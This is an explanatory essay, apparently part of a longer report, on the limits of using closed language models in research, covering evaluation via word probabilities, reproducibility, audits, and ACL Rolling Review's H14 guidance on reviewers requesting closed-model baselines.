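The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The first five words are the same in both sentences, so they don't affect the comparison. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.05, and finds the remaining words equally likely in both sentences. The grammatical sentence is then four times as probable, and the model passes. But if the most probable next word was "were", at 0.30, an interface that returned only the most probable text would show "were" without the probabilities of "are" and "is".

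Researchers can instead show a closed model both sentences and ask which is grammatical. But this is a different test, because the result also depends on the model's ability to interpret and answer a question. Studies cited by Michaelov and colleagues suggest that this format favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which closed models often are. If researchers ask every model the question, they may underestimate the grammatical ability of the open-weight models. If they use probabilities for the open-weight models and questions for the closed ones, they are comparing scores from different tests.

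The same difficulty affects tests of common sense, such as whether a model rates a camper as more likely to make a pillow by stuffing a sweater with leaves than with water. It also matters in medicine, where a doctor would want to know how confident a model is in a diagnosis. The model can output "90% sure", but that figure may not match the probability it assigned to the diagnosis.

Some APIs return the probabilities of the words the model produced. But Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, an early model from AI21 Labs, that gives probabilities for words the researcher chooses. They also know of none that reveals its internal states.

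### Which research goals a closed model can serve

Michaelov and colleagues reach a separate verdict for each kind of research:

| Research goal | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a system can do something (an existence proof) | Yes | Yes |
| Produce a solution that others can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate what a model does | Only in principle, if versions are stable | Yes |
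| Compare models | Only in principle, if researchers can also assign credit | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only in principle, if researchers also get fuller information | Yes |
| Study internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code |

A recent example of a checkable solution is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> time, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed positive number. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive multiple of *n*,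 with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

None of the three obstacles affects this result. The proof would be just as valid if OpenAI had deleted the model the next day, and nobody needs to know which component found it. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean meant what OpenAI intended, since the computer checks only whether the proof establishes that statement. Szeider found in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it did, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

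The proof does not show how often the same system fails on comparable problems. Evaluating that requires a stable system and a count of its attempts. Benchmark scores are weaker existence proofs than mathematical solutions. A high score proves that some system achieved it, as Rogers conceded in 2023, but the system may have been able to solve the problems only because of contamination.

### Audits of harm and studies of users

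Sometimes researchers want to study the closed product itself. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, so Michaelov and colleagues argue that studies of how AI affects people should generally use the systems people have, and should explain the choice. Hidden prompts and filters are less of a problem in these studies because they are part of what users experience. If a filter blocks most of a model's biased answers, testing the model without the filter would overstate the harm to users.

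Audits can also be useful without supporting a general conclusion. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice even once, its provider and users have reason to care, even if researchers can't predict how often it will happen again.

The quick patches that Rogers warned about limit what an audit shows about later versions, but they don't undo the biased answers people received from the earlier version. A patch may also be part of what the auditors wanted. The main danger is that a superficial patch makes a continuing problem look solved. Auditors can guard against this by holding back some of their test cases and trying them after the provider announces a fix.

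Researchers also have to choose whether to test a system through its API or through its website or app. A dated API version is easier to identify later, but most of the public uses the website or app, which has its own hidden instructions and updates. An audit of what the public sees therefore has to use the less stable product and record the date of each test. Its findings may not apply to other products. Blankvoort warns that researchers who test only GPT-5.2 to study how agreeable AI models are will miss the differences among models.

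### Dated versions and downloaded weights

"Only in principle" is too strict for a narrow enough claim. Suppose researchers report that the system OpenAI offered as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" answered 80% of 1,000 published questions correctly in the first week of November 2026. They give the exact prompt and settings, repeat the test to measure random variation, and publish every answer. This is good evidence about that product in that week. Michaelov and colleagues need not disagree, since their concern is with conclusions that extend to future behaviour.

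The dispute over prime numbers shows that outsiders can test research on closed models. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' replies. Narayanan and Kapoor read the replies and noticed that the models often listed the possible factors without checking them. They then tested the same dated versions on composite numbers of their own. The serious flaw they found in the study is hard to reconcile with the claim in Rogers's post that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". But they could run the new test only because OpenAI still offered those versions.

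A baseline usually has to support claims that hold beyond the week of the test. Researchers can report that their system outscored a product in November, but once the provider retires that product, nobody can test both systems on a new set of questions.

Researchers who download an open-weight model can keep it for as long as they like, though its answers may still vary. Many users quantise a model, which means storing its parameters less precisely to save memory. Hardware and software can also affect the answers, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. When two possible next words are almost tied, a difference this small can determine which one the model produces, and every later word depends on it.

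Michaelov and colleagues call such set-up details a substantial source of irreproducibility, but they do not measure the effect. The "yes" for open-weight models in their table therefore assumes that researchers report their set-up. Users of open-weight models can report theirs and rerun the test on other hardware to see whether the result holds. Providers of closed models rarely disclose these details.

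Researchers without powerful computers can pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. Michaelov and colleagues think this solves the versioning problem. That slightly overstates the case, because the company may quantise the model or update its software. But a researcher who doubts the result can download the same weights and run the test elsewhere.

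## What reviewers may ask of authors

Rogers addressed the 2023 post mainly to junior researchers, who could expect a reviewer to ask "but where's GPT-4?" Rogers told authors to explain in the paper why they had left the closed model out, and to use the post's arguments if a reviewer complained anyway. Authors could also ask a conference's chairs in advance whether they had a policy on such complaints. Rogers said reviewers and chairs who saw a colleague insisting on a closed baseline should "side with the authors and push back".

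Rogers had some influence over such policies as a programme chair of the 2023 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main NLP conferences. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* (Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki, 2023) warned reviewers against common but weak reasons for rejecting a paper, such as its failure to beat the state of the art, but did not cover closed models. According to the post, the problem became apparent only after the submission deadline, and future chairs could extend the policy.

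### Item H14

The October 2024 reviewer guidelines of ACL Rolling Review (ARR), the peer-review system that the ACL's main conferences share, list 16 common complaints that reviewers should reconsider before calling them weaknesses. Item H14 is the complaint that the authors should have compared their work with a closed model. ARR tells reviewers that this request is reasonable only if it "directly bears on the claim the authors are making".

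ARR gives two reasons why reviewers should be wary of asking for comparisons with closed models. Contamination and the general lack of information about these models may make the comparison meaningless. Reviewers who ask for it also often assume that only the best models are worth studying, but many important questions require more openness than those models offer.

H14 is weaker than the 2023 rule, under which reviewers could never require a closed model as a baseline. ARR lets reviewers require one when a paper's claim calls for it. Michaelov and colleagues overlook this exception when they say ARR tells reviewers not to ask for closed baselines. They know of no other policy on closed models at any research venue. ARR does not define "closed", so reviewers have to decide whether H14 covers an open-weight model with undisclosed training data.

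ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists Rogers as one of two leads for the October 2024 update to the guidelines, which drew on edits that Rogers and Jordan Boyd-Graber had made for ACL 2023. Noah Smith gave feedback on both the 2023 post and the new guidelines. Rogers also updated ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* (2024) at the same time. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, should now check for obvious breaches of the guidance on closed comparisons and ask the reviewer to fix them.

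In October 2026, ARR revised its documentation again to fit a new policy that limits submissions to the number its reviewers can handle. The changelog lists no change to the guidance on closed models, so H14 is probably still in place, although a changelog this short could omit an edit to a single item.

Authors can cite the reviewer guidelines when they reply to a review. If the reviewer does not change position, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) lets them report the problem to the area chair, who records whether the complaint was reasonable and taken into account. Authors must justify the report, and ARR warns them not to present a scientific disagreement as misconduct. A report does not oblige the reviewer to change anything.

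Authors can also give in, since ARR allows them to add a comparison with another baseline to their reply if a reviewer has asked for one. When the closed model is easy to query, some will probably find it safer to run the comparison than to argue.

*ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) also encourages authors who need language models to support their research to use "ethically-sourced and open models". This general recommendation has little to do with baselines. It appears in guidelines on using AI to help write papers, alongside advice on grammar checkers and literature searches, and does not require anyone to use an open model or avoid a closed one.

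### Three invented papers

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method helps, and reports that an open-weight model's score rose from 71 to 76 with it. A reviewer asks how GPT-6.2 Astra does on the same test. Under H14, the missing comparison is not a reason to reject the paper, because GPT-6.2 Astra's score would not show whether the method caused the five-point gain. The reviewer may still ask whether the authors tuned both versions of the open-weight model equally well, or whether the gain holds for a larger model.

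The answer could change if the method were a way of wording prompts. The authors could then run a closed model with and without it, and most of the unknowns would be the same in both runs, provided the system did not change between them. If the authors claim that their prompts help language models in general, this test bears on the claim, so a reviewer could request it under H14, though testing a strong open-weight model might work just as well.

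A second paper claims the best translation quality available but compares its system only with open-weight models. One better closed system would refute that claim, so a reviewer may insist on the comparison. The reviewer should name the systems to include, since ARR asks reviewers who complain of missing baselines to be specific. The authors can run the comparison or narrow their claim to the best quality among open-weight models. If they narrow it, the reviewer no longer has that reason to demand a closed baseline. Under ARR's guidelines, failing to beat the state of the art is not a fault in a paper that does not claim to do so.

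A third paper introduces a benchmark of 2,000 questions. If its authors claim that even the best current systems fail, they need to test leading closed models. If they claim only that the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, a range of open-weight models may be enough. A reviewer who asks for closed models is also asking the authors to send their questions to a provider, possibly before anyone else has used the benchmark.

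The authors could reduce that risk by testing the closed model on 200 randomly chosen questions and then removing those questions from the benchmark. If the model answered 40% correctly, the 95% margin of error would be about:

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

This would be precise enough to show that the model fails most of the questions, but not to rank two models that are three points apart. A reviewer who wants a full ranking is asking for much more than one who wants evidence that the benchmark is hard.

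### Conditions on authors who use closed models

H14 restricts reviewers but leaves authors free to use closed models. Several researchers want authors to meet further conditions, such as the one in the title of Alexis Palmer, Noah Smith and Arthur Spirling's 2024 article, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*. Spirling, a political scientist, had already argued that companies might change their training data or business models at any time, according to ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*.

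The debate has since reached psychology. In *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026) urge psychologists to prioritise open models and to standardise how they report their use of language models. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) offer a checklist for such reporting in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Killian McLoughlin and M. J. Crockett worked on both articles. With good reporting, readers can learn which system the researchers used and how, but that system may still become unavailable.

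Michaelov and colleagues ask for more. They want researchers to use an open-weight model whenever possible, and otherwise to explain how the closed model threatens their conclusions and what they did about it. They advise reviewers to require this explanation and to treat its absence as "valid grounds for rejection". They also suggest that programme chairs have authors complete a checklist with three questions:

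1. Do the paper's main claims depend on how a model trained by someone else behaves in general, beyond the occasions on which the authors tested it?
2. If so, does the paper clearly identify the system, and is it stable and available for others to test?
3. Does the paper give enough information about the model to support the claim?

Authors who answer "no" to the first question can skip the others. This exempts a paper that reports only that a system did something once, or that uses a model to generate solutions and checks them by other means. A model behind an API generally does not qualify under the second question unless its provider guarantees that the whole system, including its filters and hidden instructions, will stay the same. Authors can still answer "no" to this question if they have a strong reason, such as studying how people interact with a widely used product.

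The information needed to answer the third question depends on the claim. Text output may be enough to rank models on a dataset. To show that a design feature improved a model, researchers need to know enough about the model, including its training data, to rule out other causes. Michaelov and colleagues also consider it generally inappropriate to compare a closed product that can search the internet with a language model on its own.

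These demands could conflict for the translation paper. One reviewer could insist on a closed comparison under H14, and another could then reject the paper because the closed system is unstable. The paper could satisfy both by reporting that its system outscored a named product on a particular test in November 2026, without claiming that it will do so again. The checklist exempts such a claim, and the comparison can't support a stronger one.

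The checklist's first question covers only models trained by someone other than the authors. Read literally, it exempts a company's researchers when they make general claims about their own closed model, although outsiders have just as much trouble checking those claims.

### The case for requiring closed comparisons

Readers want to know whether a method is still useful given what the best systems can do. If a new method raises a small model's score from 71 to 76 while a cheap commercial system scores 95 without it, the method may be sound but of little use. Researchers deciding what to work on next have good reason to want the commercial system's score.

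Authors may also know a closed model's score and leave it out. If they follow Rogers's advice to claim only an improvement over the best open system, the claim is true, but readers do not learn that score. If reviewers never ask about closed models, authors can omit one because it makes their results look unimpressive and give methodological reasons instead.

Another argument for including closed models is that many people use them. A paper about the errors users encounter, or about the best tool for a job, may be irrelevant if it covers only models that few people choose. The European Open Source AI Index, a guide to how open AI models are, replies that research limited to proprietary models also gives an incomplete picture. That is a reason to include both kinds rather than to leave closed models out.

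A laboratory without powerful computers may also find it cheaper to pay for a few thousand API calls to a closed model than to run a large open-weight one. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that low cost does not make an unreliable conclusion reliable. They add that companies now host open-weight models cheaply, and that the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar European project give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used ones. Hosting helps researchers who only need to query a model, but retraining a very large one is still expensive.

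These arguments justify asking for a comparison with a closed model more often than Rogers would have in 2023, but not requiring one in every paper. H14 already covers papers that claim practical superiority. The remaining dispute concerns papers that make no such claim but would interest few readers if a commercial system had already solved the problem. A reviewer of such a paper could reasonably suggest adding a closed model's score as a reference point, without treating its absence as a flaw in the evidence.

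### How far open-weight models trail

The case for asking authors to compare against closed models depends partly on how much better those models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open-weight models roughly 4–6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. The lag changes over time, so these figures may be out of date.

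Contamination or developers' efforts to do well on well-known tests could explain why open-weight models came closer on the public benchmarks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that the leading Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American closed labs, though he also calls the Chinese models genuinely strong.

Leading open-weight models lag closed ones by less than a year, which weakens the case for requiring closed models. A reviewer who suspects that a method helps only weak models can ask the authors to try it on a leading open-weight model. That would test the suspicion directly, which a closed model's score would not do.

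Because open models lag so little behind closed ones, authors who avoid closed models can no longer say that a strong baseline would have to be closed. Reviewers can reasonably object if these authors compare their system only with an old, weak open model. The short lag also makes it harder for authors who rely on a closed model to argue that no open model would do.

Critics of closed baselines should be careful with these figures, however, because each one comes from comparing open models with closed ones. Michaelov and colleagues argue that such comparisons are unreliable, so researchers should generally not choose a closed model for its reported performance alone. Anyone who accepts that argument cannot also treat a short lag as firm evidence that open-weight models are good enough. The figures are more useful as rough comparisons of whole systems, and they don't show why one system is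 ahead.

### Closed models in published research

Closed models are common in research despite the objections. Michaelov and colleagues cite several surveys, including a 2026 review of clinical medicine, and conclude that the use of closed models is in many cases growing. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 250 papers whose methods needed open weights and more than 130 that used closed models. In the second group, researchers used closed models almost exclusively for prompting, which means sending inputs and studying the outputs. Most studies that retrained a model or examined its internals needed the weights. The sample does not show what share of all research uses closed models, but it suggests that researchers choose them mainly for work that an API allows.

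No published study appears to have measured whether H14 changed what reviewers ask for. Authors' reports would be a poor guide, because ARR introduced them in the same month as H14, so there are no earlier reports to compare. The code for breaches of H14, I10, also covers unnecessary requests for other experiments. A fall in requests for closed models after October 2024 could also be due to stronger open models. The gap between open and closed models was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1, according to *How far behind are open models?*.

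Researchers could count how often reviewers asked for a named closed model before and after the change, and check each request against the paper's claims. ACL Rolling Review's *Update to ARR Data Collection License Agreements* (2026) allows the collection of donated paper drafts, review texts and authors' reports from the May 2026 cycle onwards. Donated data on papers that were not accepted stays confidential for two years after submission, so outsiders will have to wait to study the papers that unreasonable requests may have harmed most.

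A fall in such requests would not prove that reviewers had changed their minds. ARR has them score a paper's soundness separately from their excitement about it, and accepts that excitement is a matter of taste they need not explain. A reviewer who believes GPT-6.2 Astra has made a method pointless can follow H14, ask for no comparison, and still give the paper a low excitement score.
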